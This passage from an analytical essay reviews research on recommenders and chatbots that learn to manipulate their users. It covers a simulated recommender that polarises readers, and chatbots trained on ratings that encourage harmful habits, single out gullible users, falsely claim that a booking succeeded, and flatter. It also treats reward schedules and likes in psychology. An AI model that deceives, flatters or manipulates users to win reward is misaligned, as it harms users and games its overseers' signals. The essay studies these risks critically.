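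To see why this might increase total clicks, suppose the factor is always 1.1. A recommender that shows the strong-left reader 30 left-wing articles can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it shows five right-wing articles first, it can expect only half a click from them, but her probability of clicking on a left-wing article rises to 0.4 × 1.1⁵, or about 0.64. It can then expect about 16 clicks from the remaining 25 articles. Her probability of clicking on a right-wing article is only 0.1, compared with at least 0.4 for a left-wing one, so a recommender that knew which side she was on and counted only the next click would never show her a right-wing article.

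The recommender doesn't see any of these probabilities. It sees only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of them the reader clicked. It learns by *tabular Q-learning*, which keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it updates the table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

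Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$ sets how much later reward counts. The simulation uses $\gamma = 0.999$, so a click at the end of the session counts almost as much as one now. If a state late in the session tends to lead to many clicks, the term with $\gamma$ passes its high value back, one step at a time, to the actions that led there.

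Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender on the five readers, drawn at random, then ran 10,000 sessions with each reader to see what it had learned. With a left-wing reader, it spent most of the first quarter of the session *probing*, showing her centrist and left-wing articles and recording what she clicked. In the second quarter it *polarised* her by showing her mainly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked. In the second half it *harvested* the result by showing her mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It had no way to polarise the centrist, and settled on showing her the articles she already liked.

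Researchers would look for this behaviour in a real feed, and it meets the definition of exploiting user tampering. If tastes were fixed, a recommender would gain nothing by continuing to show right-wing articles to someone it had already identified as left-wing. Nobody programmed the three phases, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers retrained the recommender and when they tested it on more extreme readers that it had not encountered in training.

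Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared it with a crude recommender that picks articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has earned the most clicks per article. The crude recommender collected nearly as many clicks, which they find worrying because it means training settled on polarising readers even though other policies did about as well. I think the comparison shows less than it seems to. Ten random recommendations include about three articles from the opposing side, so the crude recommender also polarises its readers a little and benefits from it. A recommender that never showed opposing articles to partisan readers would make a cleaner comparison.

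Kasirzadeh and Evans used tabular Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, whereas the neural network versions used in industry might miss a polarising strategy even when it would earn more reward. The simulation therefore shows only the best policy in a small world where polarising readers increases reward. If real readers closed the app when shown opposing articles, the same algorithm would learn not to show those articles.

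### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

A chatbot can influence someone in more ways than a choice between three news sources can. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot model from Meta, to get good ratings from simulated users. In each round, the chatbot held many short conversations with another language model, which played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The program treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then adjusted the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the top group and fewer like those in the bottom group.

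They did this in four environments:

| Environment | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user wants to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | To encourage it |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
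| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |

The chatbot had already been through safety training and started out behaving well almost everywhere. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

In these first runs every user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy-talk. Many people who ask for help with their drinking would give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that encouraged them to drink. So Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into a majority who rated replies sensibly and a minority who rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Each conversation began with a description of the user, and the descriptions of the minority implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned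 to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions used cues other than gullibility.

How the program selects conversations may help explain how so few users could have such an effect. In the paper's algorithm, the program ranks all the conversations together and counts only the top sixteenth, about 6%, as thumbs-up. If the 2% gave very high ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples. A company that collected thumbs-up from whoever chose to press the button might have a similar problem, since those people may not be typical.

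The behaviour was also hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original. With 2% of users vulnerable, there was no difference in scores, as expected if the chatbot misbehaves only when it reads a particular kind of description. When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning can differ from what produces the reply, so this doesn't settle whether the chatbot was scheming or had learned to produce excuses along with the behaviour.

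### Gaming, input tampering and changing what someone does

Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming". They think "tampering" better suits deeper, more lasting changes to a person, such as changes in her values. The choice is reasonable, but "feedback gaming" groups together behaviours that a company would have to fix in different ways. One way to separate them is by what would stop each behaviour from earning reward.

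Therapy-talk and political-questions are cases of gaming. The user wants encouragement or agreement, the chatbot provides it, and she rates that one reply. She would give the same rating if she could see everything the chatbot had done. The flaw is in what she rewards, and the chatbot exploits it without changing her or hiding anything it did.

In booking-assistance, the lie is input tampering. The user wants a ticket, and it is fine to reward a chatbot for getting her one. But her rating depends on what she believes happened, and the chatbot gives her a false belief about the booking, much as the agent put fake diamonds in front of its own camera. If the app showed her the error message, lying would no longer earn the chatbot a good rating.

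Action-advice is different because the chatbot changes what the user does. She asks whether to try smoking, the chatbot plays down the risks, and she tries it and enjoys it. Her later ratings go up because she is in a better mood. An error log wouldn't help her. The chatbot misleads her about smoking, but her better mood when she rates the conversation comes from an experience she really had (in the simulation, at least). This differs from input tampering, even though both hide information. To remove the incentive, the company would have to keep the effects of her decision out of the reward.

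This environment also most clearly combines influence, payoff and credit. The advice affects what she does, and what she does raises her ratings. The program then scores the whole conversation and trains on every reply in it, so the early advice gets credit for the later ratings. The polarising recommender has the same structure, but over thirty recommendations instead of two turns. Some of the booking conversations belong here too, because talking someone out of a trip also changes what she does.

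In action-advice, though, the researchers programmed the payoff into the simulated users, as Kasirzadeh and Evans did. Anyone who takes the harmful action has a good experience, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic.

On this sorting, the paper's best-known result, the targeting of the 2%, is a case of gaming. The chatbot learned to recognise people who would reward bad advice, but it didn't make anyone more gullible. That is alarming if the advice is to keep drinking, but it isn't evidence that a chatbot will learn to change people over time. Williams and colleagues looked for stronger effects in conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase compared with conversations of one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to produce stronger effects, which may be right, but their experiments don't show it.

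### From simulated audiences to real ones

El and Zou (2025) also used simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*, but they checked one of their results on people. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each time, 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that the majority preferred, with or without the audience's written reasons.

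Training models to compete for an audience made their messages more popular and usually less honest. In the most striking case, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The same training also made Llama's posts more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

The paper's abstract lists a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised the share of deceptive pitches from 2.28% to 2.41%, a relative increase of less than 6%.

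To check the result on people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one by a trained Llama and one by the original model. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. So a model can learn from simulated customers how to appeal to real ones. We can't tell whether false claims helped, since only a small share of the pitches contained any. The training scored each message on a single choice, so it didn't reward any lasting effect on the audience. In that respect, a pitch that wins with a false claim is more like the booking lie than the polarising recommender.

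### Evidence from products that people use

In the best-known case involving a deployed chatbot, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

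User approval was part of the reward in training, and it also helped the update get through review. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but users in a small live test liked the update, and OpenAI launched it. The review resembles the outer round of selection in population-based training, with people doing the selecting.

The episode supports the claim that training on ratings can produce flattery, though OpenAI changed several things at once and can't say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT learned to change its users. The ratings used to train the update must have come from conversations before its release, so the updated model can't have learned from its own effects on people. The simplest explanation is that some people already liked agreeable answers, which would make this a case of gaming.

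In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if people tire of flattery. But if a chatbot gradually made people easier to please, a measure of satisfaction over several months would reward it for doing so, while a myopic reward, such as a rating of a single answer, mostly would not.

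Meta has published a more controlled test, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They then trained chatbots using this prediction as a reward, at different weights, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned real users to one of three versions. A moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a heavier one by 28%. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the 28% increase means roughly three more hearts per ten thousand messages.

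The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers optimized too strongly for the reward, the chatbot began repeating closing lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". People often leave a heart when a conversation ends well, so these lines were an easy way to imitate that moment. I would also call this gaming. The reward model predicts the reaction to a single message, so making someone more affectionate next month doesn't increase the reward. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot, but they note that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model. This may be one reason companies haven't trained chatbots to change people over months, even if they would gain from it.

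Real users also seem to reward flattery less than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how agreeable the responses were in three sets of human judgements, including one from Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote between two chatbots' responses. Voters there preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. Agreement is often deserved, so even this small gap overstates the reward for flattery.

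But some gaps were larger than the average. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 23.4 percentage points when a user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid. In another dataset, with annotators from five countries, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims. So the reward for flattery depends a lot on who is judging and on the topic. A chatbot that flattered everyone would gain little, but the 2% experiment suggests that a chatbot doesn't have to flatter everyone if it can tell where flattery is rewarded. User profiles might help it tell. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile just before a test question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

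There is more direct evidence that chatbots can influence people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who used agreeable chatbots came away with more extreme and more certain views, and trusted those chatbots more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people use four versions of a chatbot that range from objective to heavily sycophantic. Researchers in a study like this decide how much the chatbot flatters, so they can measure how flattery affects people, but not whether a chatbot would learn to flatter in order to influence them.

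### What has happened only in simulation

There is good evidence that flattering chatbots can shift real people's opinions, and that training on users' reactions produces more of those reactions. But no study here shows a deployed system receiving more reward *because* it had changed its users. Kuaishou's extra viewing time and Meta's extra hearts could both have come entirely from giving people more of what they already liked.

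The evidence that training can reward a system for changing people also comes only from simulations. The recommender that gave up clicks to polarise its readers and the chatbot that talked users into smoking both learned from simulated people, whom researchers had designed so that these strategies would earn reward. The targeting of a vulnerable 2% of users was also simulated, but it could arise more easily in the real world because it requires only that a few people reward bad advice and that something in their profiles identifies them.

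A company with a large feed could test whether a recommender learns to change its viewers. It could train two recommenders on the same logs, one to maximise the next click and the other to maximise clicks over a month, and give each to a random group of viewers. Afterwards it could show both groups the same random selection of clips. If the second recommender had early on passed over clips its viewers were likely to click, and those viewers now clicked more than the other group on the kinds of clip it had promoted, that would be good evidence that it had learned to change them.

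## How control over rewards trains a person

That test could show that a recommender had learned to change its viewers, but not that the viewers had learned from rewards, as the trained learner framing requires. Psychologists have models of learning from rewards that are exact enough to test, and several teams have used them to steer people's choices on purpose.

### A learning rule for the person

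The simplest model gives each option a value $V$, the reward a person expects from choosing it. After she chooses the option and receives a reward $r$, she updates the value:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The term $r - V$ is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward she received and the reward she expected. The *learning rate* $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each prediction error changes her expectation. *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* uses this rule to model how people chose against an opponent. The same rule, with an added term for later rewards, trained Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarising recommender, so much the same arithmetic can describe the feed and the person watching it.

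The model also needs a rule that turns values into choices. If our viewer has a spare moment and can either open the app or read a book, a common choice rule is

$$P(\text{app}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V_{\text{app}} - V_{\text{book}})}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference in value governs her choice. At $\beta = 0$ she might as well toss a coin, and at a very high $\beta$ she almost always picks whichever option she values more.

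Here are three updates with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 5$. The book's value stays at 0.2. A funny clip gives a reward of 1 and a dull one gives 0.

| Visit to the app | Reward | New value of the app | Chance that she picks the app next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0 | 27% |
| First | 1 | 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30 | 62% |
| Second | 0 | 0.30 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.30) = 0.21 | 51% |
| Third | 1 | 0.21 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.21) = 0.447 | 77% |

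Two funny clips in three visits have raised her chance of choosing the clips over the book from one in four to three in four. The value she assigns to the book hasn't changed, because in this model she learns only about the option she chooses. If the book had become gripping in the meantime, she wouldn't know. Anyone who controls the rewards of both options can exploit this by making the book gripping only when she is unlikely to pick it up.

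### Reward schedules

A *reward schedule* is the rule for which actions are rewarded and when. Psychologists worked out the standard kinds with animals in a Skinner box, a cage in which a rat presses a lever or a pigeon pecks a key for food. On a *ratio* schedule, the reward depends on how many times the animal acts. On an *interval* schedule, the animal is rewarded for its first action after some time has passed.

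| Schedule | When an action pays | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of actions | A café card that earns a free coffee after ten |
| Variable ratio | After a number of actions that varies around an average | A slot machine |
| Fixed interval | At the first action after a set time | Opening an app for its daily puzzle |
| Variable interval | At the first action after a time that varies | Checking whether a friend has replied |

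An app can use more than one reward schedule. Swiping through a feed resembles a variable-ratio schedule, because each swipe brings a new clip and the user can't predict which clips will be good. Checking a post for likes is closer to a variable-interval schedule, because checking twice as often doesn't bring in more likes.

Animals on a variable-ratio schedule tend to respond fast and steadily. When an experimenter stops the food, the animal gradually stops responding, which psychologists call *extinction*. Extinction usually takes longer after an intermittent schedule such as this than after a reward for every response. This is much of why the comparison between feeds and slot machines is persuasive, since it implies that a person whose app rewards her only occasionally may keep checking long after the rewards stop.

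The learning rule above predicts the opposite. If every visit to the app had rewarded her, its value would be close to 1, and if only one visit in five had, its value would hover around 0.2. Once the rewards stop, each visit multiplies the value by 0.7 in both cases. The value of the app that always rewarded her stays about five times as high as the other's, so she should give it up later.

A plausible explanation for the animals' behavior is that a learner also has to notice that something has changed. If every swipe used to bring a user a good clip, a single dud is evidence of a change. If one swipe in five did, at random, she would still have about an 11% chance of seeing ten duds in a row with nothing changed ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$), so such a run gives her little reason to give up. A model that tracks only average reward leaves out this need to detect change.

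### Equal rewards, unequal choices

People choose an option more often when it pays more than the alternative. To isolate the effect of timing, *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) proposed a task in which two options carry the same number of rewards. A person chooses between them 100 times and after each choice learns only whether the chosen option paid. Each option carries a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials. The designer decides which 25, aiming to get the person to choose one option, the *target*, as often as possible. If the designer's schedule had no effect, the person would choose the target half the time.

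There are about $6 \times 10^{46}$ ways to place the rewards. An obvious one relies on first impressions, putting all of the target's rewards at the start and all of the other option's rewards at the end. Dan and Loewenstein tried this on a simulated person who learned by the rule above, and the bias was only 55%. For example, a learner might choose the target on 22 of the first 25 trials, on 29 of the middle 50, after its rewards ran out, and on just 4 of the last 25, when the other option gave a reward every time.

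When Dan and Loewenstein had a computer search for the schedule that worked best on this learner, the bias rose to 64%. They also tried a schedule optimised for CATIE, a different model of choice in which people follow trends and tend to repeat their choices. On the original learner, this schedule produced a bias of 53%, less than the obvious schedule did. The gap widened when schedules could adapt to each choice. The adaptive schedule built on the right model reached 70%, compared with 52% for one built on the wrong model.

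These percentages all come from simulated learners. They show how much a designer could achieve with timing alone, and how much of that depends on the right model of the learner. A company with a wrong theory of its users might train them less effectively than one that followed common sense.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) avoided choosing a theory. They trained a neural network on records of 484 people doing the task under ordinary schedules, so that it could predict each person's next choice. They then trained a second program, the *adversary*, to place the rewards. The adversary earned a point each time the simulated person chose the target, and it had to give each option its 25 rewards. It was trained only on the network because training it on people would have been far too slow.

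Then 157 people recruited online played against the adversary, earning a cent for each reward. They chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% for the network, so the adversary kept most of its advantage with real people.

In simulated games against the network, the adversary usually began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, it rewarded that option only some of the time, which saved rewards for later and hardly affected the choices. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. It also had to assign 25 rewards to the other option, and it placed them where they were unlikely to be found. One kind of player tended to try the other option once and come straight back after getting nothing. With these players, the adversary put a reward on the other option just after they had left it.

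This works well because the person rarely picks the other option when it holds a reward. Under the learning rule with $\beta = 5$, if she values the target at 0.6 and the other option at 0.1, she picks the target about 92% of the time. If an adversary hides ten rewards on the other option at moments like this, she will find fewer than one of them on average. Given what she has seen, she then has good reason to think that the other option rarely gives a reward.

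Real people did not simply follow the rule, though. When Dezfouli and colleagues set the adversary trained on human data against a simulated learner that did, the bias was only 55.2%. An adversary trained on that simple learner produced a bias of 58.1% against the network that imitated people. Dan and Loewenstein had found the same pattern with two artificial learners, whereas one of the two models here was based on human behaviour.

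The team also tried a game in which the size of the reward mattered. A person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and paid nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to leave both sides with equal earnings, repaid more, and people's investments grew over the rounds. Whether the training is good for the person therefore depends on the goal someone gives the adversary.

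A third experiment shows a kind of influence that the trained learner framing doesn't cover. People had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, and the adversary rearranged the order of the shapes. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary didn't give or withhold any reward, so the result isn't evidence about training by reward. This kind of influence works through attention, and a feed could use it too.

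### A predictable schedule won the competition

Dan and Loewenstein also invited other researchers to design schedules for a Choice Engineering Competition. It had a static track for schedules fixed in advance and a dynamic track for programs that could respond to each choice. The 3,521 participants, recruited online, each faced one of the submitted designs.

*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the design that produced the largest bias, called RaCaS for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account from its designers, the idea came from testing static schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers suspected that people enjoyed this feeling, so they built a program to provide it for one option only.

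At the start of a session, the program rewarded every second click on the target. After eleven trials it rewarded every third click, then every fourth, then every fifth, and towards the end it shortened the intervals again. As long as the person stayed with the target, she could work out the pattern, see it change and work it out again. If she tried the other option, the pattern stopped, and it resumed only when she had committed to the target again. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, the program made the pattern easier. It placed rewards on the other option only when the target was also about to give one, or at the end of the session when it had to.

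People facing RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time on average. The program's two nearly identical versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%, and both beat every other design in the competition. RaCaS is close to a fixed-ratio schedule whose ratio slowly changes, so this result may surprise readers who have heard that feeds hook people with unpredictable rewards.

The regularity of the rewards may not explain RaCaS's effect on people's choices. RaCaS also hid the other option's rewards, as the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues had done, and that alone would steer a learner who ignored patterns. Testing a version that gave rewards at irregular intervals, but just as often and with the same hiding, would separate the two explanations. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether people liked the predictability, a sense of control, or something else about the pattern.

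Being steered cost the participants a little money. Those facing RaCaS collected about 25 rewards on average, which is what they would have earned by clicking at random. Those with little preference for either option earned 28, and the rest earned 24.6. At a cent per reward, the difference is about three and a half cents. People may have little reason to resist being steered when only a few cents are at stake, and we can't assume that the same schedule would steer someone who knew that she was losing sleep or money over it.

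The competition's organisers, however, conclude in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that designs based on quantitative models shaped behaviour best. Technion UK's press release *Beyond intuition* (2025) identifies the winner as a schedule built on CATIE, the model that performed badly in the earlier simulation because the simulated learner followed a different rule. RaCaS, by contrast, came from intuition about people. The most likely explanation is that these claims concern different tracks, with CATIE best among fixed schedules and RaCaS best overall. Even on the static track, the model's advantage was modest, since the RaCaS team's best fixed schedule, also designed by intuition, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner.

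For the argument about engagement products, the agreement between these studies matters more than their dispute. Two different designs, one found by a neural network and the other based on two students' hunch, each led people to choose the target option about 70% of the time over 100 choices, even though it gave no more rewards than the alternative. The heavy TikTok users in the Washington Post's figures swipe through about 1,400 clips a day, though a swipe is not a choice between two buttons.

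### Whether steering changes the learner

An adversary can get someone to choose the target by feeding misleading experiences to a learner who stays the same, or by changing how she learns. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that adversarial schedules do something closer to changing how she learns. They fit neural networks to people's behaviour on the same two kinds of task, the choice between two options and the key-pressing task. The networks are small enough that a researcher can map everything they might do.

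If such a network repeatedly receives the same event, such as an unrewarded choice of one option, its preference drifts towards a resting level called a *fixed point*. In the two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices was −0.24 under ordinary conditions and +1.11 under adversarial ones. On a log-odds scale, these correspond to choosing one option about 44% and 75% of the time. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of a person's decisions and doesn't just win individual trials.

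The schedule may have changed how people learn, but a learner with a fixed rule could produce a similar result. Under an adversarial schedule, a person mostly goes unrewarded for choosing the target while she still values it highly, so she tends to choose it again. A network fitted to her choices could represent this as a new resting level even if her learning rate and everything else about her had not changed. A stronger test would be to move people to an ordinary schedule afterwards and check whether they still learn differently.

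George and colleagues also report that a person's behaviour beforehand predicts how far an adversary can steer them, with a correlation of −0.60, and that 36% of people resisted. Those who resisted had almost no initial preference for either option, and some may not have been paying attention. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for researchers, warns that participants quite often press buttons at random, especially when nothing outside the task rewards them for doing well. Such participants would look indifferent at the start and be impossible to steer.

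The paper proposes an audit in which an investigator fits one of these networks to each user's behaviour and flags anyone whose fixed point has moved outside the normal range. The audit would work best where the logs include the rewards, as they do in a laboratory task. A feed's logs contain clicks and seconds watched, but not rewards such as whether our viewer laughed.

### Likes and the pace of posting

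Likes are easier to study because the platform counts them. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. They compared posting a picture for likes to an animal pressing a lever for food, and tested whether people posted sooner when they had been getting more likes.

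Their model comes from research on how fast animals respond. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means going without the likes that another post would have brought. A simple way to write this is to let $\tau$ be the gap between posts and $\bar{R}$ the average reward per day, and to suppose that effort costs $C/\tau$ and waiting costs $\bar{R}\tau$. The total cost is lowest at

$$\tau = \sqrt{C/\bar{R}}$$

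With $C = 4$ and a reward rate of $\bar{R} = 1$, the best gap between posts is two days. If the reward rate rises to 4, the best gap falls to one day. The person in the full model adjusts her pace after each post, without calculating the best gap. The adjustment depends on the prediction error, which is the difference between what the post brought her, after costs, and what she had come to expect.

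For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model fitted the timing of posts better than one in which people posted at a steady rate. The gap between posts was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter when the estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, it was 8%, 16% and 18% shorter. For each 1% rise in the reward rate, Instagram users shortened their gaps by 0.34%, somewhat less than the roughly 0.5% predicted by the square root formula.

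Data like these can't rule out a common cause. Someone on holiday may post more often and also get more likes, without the likes affecting how often she posts. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. The effect is modest, but the likes clearly caused it.

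The likes did not affect everyone. Lindström and colleagues identified four groups, one of which had such low learning rates that the steady-rate model described its members better. They also say their data don't show whether heavy use is addictive. A person who posts more when her posts are well received may just be responding sensibly to an audience.

In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) fitted the same kind of model to the Instagram posts of 7,718 adolescents and 8,895 adults in their thirties. The adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher, but learning rates varied so much within each group that the standardised difference was only 0.08. If learning rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher one than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time.

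A high learning rate doesn't mean heavy use either. The adolescents in this sample received about twice as many likes per post as the adults, yet posted less often, every 2.2 days on average compared with every 1.3. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues point out that someone who reacts strongly to likes also loses interest quickly when they don't come. The learning rule has the same property, because $\alpha$ multiplies the effect of getting fewer likes than expected as well as the effect of getting more.

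The team found a clearer difference between adolescents and adults in mood. In an experiment with 194 people, again using memes, they cut the number of likes from around 30 per post to between 6 and 18. Adolescents' mood fell by about twice as much as adults', though the change in likes did not affect the two groups' posting speed differently. Likes may therefore matter to young people in ways that don't show up in how often they post.

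### Habit in frequent posters

Many people keep posting after the likes stop, though someone who posts only for likes should slow down. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) tested whether habit, alongside reward learning, helps explain this. They used posts by 2,696 people on Twitter, now X. They developed their methods on 1,138 of these people, then repeated the analysis on the other 1,558, as they had publicly committed to do.

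The study compared seven models of how often people post. In some, people posted at a constant or slowly changing rate. In a habit model, they repeated their own recent pace whatever the response. In reward learning models, they posted faster when likes were plentiful. The best models combined reward learning with habit, with individual weights for each person. For example, someone might usually post every two days, while reward learning alone would make her wait four days after a run of ignored posts. If her weights are 0.8 for habit and 0.2 for reward learning, she waits 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 days, only 0.4 days longer than usual.

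Turner and colleagues also looked for a pattern that habit alone could not produce. In simulations, only users modeled with reward learning posted sooner than usual after a post that did better than the ones before it. If that pattern shows up in real data, a habit-only explanation must be wrong, however well it fits in other ways. They found little support for the idea that people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. A model with this feature fit best in the first sample, but a simpler model fit better in the second.

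The more often people posted, the more habitual their posting was. Older users and men also posted more habitually, while younger people and women adjusted their posting more in response to likes. The age finding agrees with the small age difference on Instagram.

The most frequent posters seem to respond less to likes, relative to their own habits. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the trained learner framing, in which rewards control heavy users most tightly. Likes may have trained these users at first, and the habit may then have continued on its own, which would fit how psychologists usually describe habits. The finding can't show this, because it comes from comparing different people rather than following each person from their first post.

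"Habit" is also a loose label here, since the model measures only whether a person's posting pace resembles her recent pace. A shop that tweets an offer every Friday would look habitual even if nobody acted automatically, and the sample includes at least one account with over 40 million followers, which probably has staff. Half the people in each sample averaged about one like per post or fewer, and they typically went about two days between posts, so if the platform trained them, it did so with very few rewards, days apart.

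### Other users supply the likes

In all the field data on likes, the rewards came from other people. A woman who posts a picture of her tomatoes to a gardening forum and gets 40 likes has learned something from 40 gardeners. The forum didn't decide that they would like her picture, whereas the laboratory adversary decided on every trial which option would be rewarded.

A platform has some control over likes. It designed the button, it chooses how many people see each post, and it could hold back notifications to deliver them in a batch. Showing a new user's first posts to an unusually large audience would resemble how the adversary began, by rewarding the target repeatedly. But none of these field studies measured what the platform did. To show that a platform trained its users, researchers would need a record of how it distributed attention, and preferably an experiment in which the platform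 varied that distribution at random.

The experiments with memes test control over rewards more directly, because the researchers set the number of likes themselves. They show that whoever controls the likes can influence how soon people post and how they feel. They don't show whether any platform uses that control to train people.

Posting is also a minority of what people do on these apps. Our viewer spends her evenings watching clips and rarely posts, so we can learn little about her from a model of the gaps between posts. The felt reward that keeps her swiping is a laugh or a moment of interest, which the studies of likes don't measure.

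### The variable-ratio claim

In *The Social Dilemma*, Toscano and Harris compare feeds to slot machines. They could mean that the rewards on a feed arrive unpredictably, which is hard to deny. They could also mean that the company, like a casino, sets the odds to keep people swiping as long as possible, but there is no public evidence that any recommender runs a calibrated variable-ratio schedule.

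To run such a schedule, the recommender would have to hold good clips back. Suppose it predicts that our viewer will love five clips and skip twenty. To keep the odds at one in five, it would have to scatter the good clips among the bad ones instead of showing her all five straight away. A recommender that earns reward for the playing time of each clip, like Kuaishou's, loses some reward on every clip she skips, which gives it an incentive to show the good ones first. One that earned its reward from return visits could in principle learn that spacing out the good clips brings people back. Its logs would then show it regularly passing over the clip with the highest predicted score, and doing so more often after a success.

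The research on likes doesn't fill this gap. Lindström and colleagues note that their central prediction, faster responses when rewards are plentiful, holds on both ratio and interval schedules, so finding the pattern on Instagram doesn't show which schedule its users are on. The competition didn't favour unpredictable rewards either, since RaCaS won with a pattern that people could follow. But the competition measured only people's choices while rewards were still arriving. A variable-ratio schedule might do worse on that measure and still keep people checking for longer after the rewards stopped.

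Even so, a person can still learn on an accidental schedule. A recommender designed to match her taste will still misjudge it on many swipes, and the result may feel much the same to her as a slot machine. But without evidence of calibration, a critic can't claim that the company, or its algorithm, found the odds that hold people best. If the schedule is accidental rather than calibrated, duds should become rarer as recommenders get better at predicting what people like, and the feed should come to resemble a vending machine more than a slot machine. Viewers would then have more reason to open it, but if the results on extinction carry over to feeds, they would also give up sooner when the good clips stopped coming.

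## When trained behaviour amounts to wireheading

The claim that an app has wireheaded a user must mean more than that it trained her. A viewer whose app has trained her to open it forty times a day may still be getting what she opens it for. If the clips are funny and she laughs, her reward system is working as usual, and someone else has only arranged when the clips arrive. Parents, teachers and employers also arrange other people's rewards.

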